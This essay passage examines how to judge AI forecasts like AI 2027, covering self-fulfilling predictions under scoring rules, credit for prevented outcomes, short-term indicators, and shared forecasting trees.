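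The grading shows only that Kokotajlo anticipated the general direction of AI unusually well, particularly in technical matters, and was less reliable about its effects on society. That is a good reason to read his next scenario carefully, but not enough to determine how much probability to give it.

### When a forecast changes what happens

Proper scoring rules assume that publishing a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasts can attract money and talent, or prompt regulation. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

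If a forecast tends to fulfil itself, even a proper scoring rule can reward dishonesty. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance if a respected forecaster announces 0 percent and an 80 percent chance if they announce 100 percent, with the chance rising linearly in between. The only announcement that matches the resulting probability is 50 percent, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Announcing either 0 or 100 percent has an expected score of 0.20, which is better because lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster gains by claiming certainty.

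A warning can make the outcome it describes more likely. *AI 2027* expresses the hope that its events won't happen, but a critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* replies that people broadly receive the scenario as a recommendation, whatever its intent. If so, it could encourage the race it warns about. The problem is even clearer with Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a "wish list" and which was published to make the future it describes more likely.

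Authors can partly solve this by publishing two probabilities, one that assumes governments ignore their warning and one that allows for its influence. Suppose they put the chance of a race at 80 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Scorers should use the 50 percent figure, since it is meant to describe the world in which the warning exists. The 80 percent figure is a conditional forecast that scorers may never be able to test.

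### Prevented or simply wrong?

The absence of a predicted disaster hardly supports forecasters who say their warning worked. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that unlicensed training is dangerous, and the government introduces licences. Under the licences, the chance of going several years without an accident is 90 percent if the danger is real and 99 percent if it isn't. Several years without an accident would then lower the reader's probability that the danger was real only slightly, from 50 to 48 percent.

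Near-misses would be much more informative. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of finding a serious near-miss in a dangerous world where no accident had happened, but only a 5 percent chance in a safe one, finding one would raise the probability that the danger was real to about 90 percent. Outcomes in places that ignored the warning would be even more informative. If accidents were common in countries without licences and rare in similar countries with them, the case that licences prevented accidents would be strong.

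Forecasters who want credit for preventing an outcome also need evidence that their forecast influenced the decision. Minutes, drafts or testimony could show that officials used it and weren't already planning the same measure. *AI 2027* would have a weak claim to credit for the training pauses of 2026. The pauses may have slowed progress, but the companies attributed them to their own security incidents.

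Another check is to compare a quantitative model's inputs with the actual figures from before anyone intervened. Scott Alexander compared inputs with actual figures for the forecasts of Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who estimated in 2020 when computing power would be sufficient for transformative AI. In a passage that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*, he finds that both came close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was 200 percent. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the actual rate a 243-fold one. Suppose a treaty caps training and a forecast event then fails to arrive. If the inputs matched the model until the treaty, prevention is a plausible explanation, but if they had already fallen short, the forecast was probably too fast anyway.

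### Partial remedies

The simplest way to get more evidence is to add short-term indicators, each with its own probability. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists two tasks in each of five areas, including mathematics, logistics and video. It gives one task in each area about an 80 percent chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and a harder one about 20 percent. If these probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage, on average, four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Ten results are still few, and a single improvement in AI could affect several of them. Sarma and colleagues add that people who are well calibrated on precise short-term questions may do badly on vague long-term ones. Good results on indicators therefore support the early part of a tree more than its endings.

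Several forecasters could also put probabilities on the same tree. They would then answer the same questions, so no one could score better by choosing easier ones, and each would have a score for the branch that happened, whichever branch they had expected. FutureSearch (2026) describes something close to this. Five of its forecasters studied the *AI 2027* timelines model before publication and adapted it with their own assumptions. They expected superhuman coders later than its authors did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The authors moved towards the later dates during 2025, then back early in 2026. But forecasters who adapt the same model may share its mistakes, and 20 people forecasting five events still have only five events to learn from. If 32 people each bet on a different path through five yes-or-no branch points, one of them is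 certain to get all five right, regardless of skill.

Forecasters could get more results by building trees for older technologies, using only what people knew at the time. Forty trees with five resolved branch points each would provide 200 resolved conditional forecasts, compared with 36 in the earlier calculation, though branch points within one technology's history wouldn't be fully independent. The main difficulty is hindsight, since anyone building a tree for nuclear power today knows roughly what happened.

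Forecasts published in the past avoid this problem, but their record is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recalls reviewing well-known futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding both the results and the reasoning generally wrong. But few old forecasts included probabilities or alternative branches, so they are a better test of confident single predictions than of branching forecasts. Forecasters could still use them to find common errors, such as underestimating how long factories take to build, and check whether a new branching forecast repeats them.
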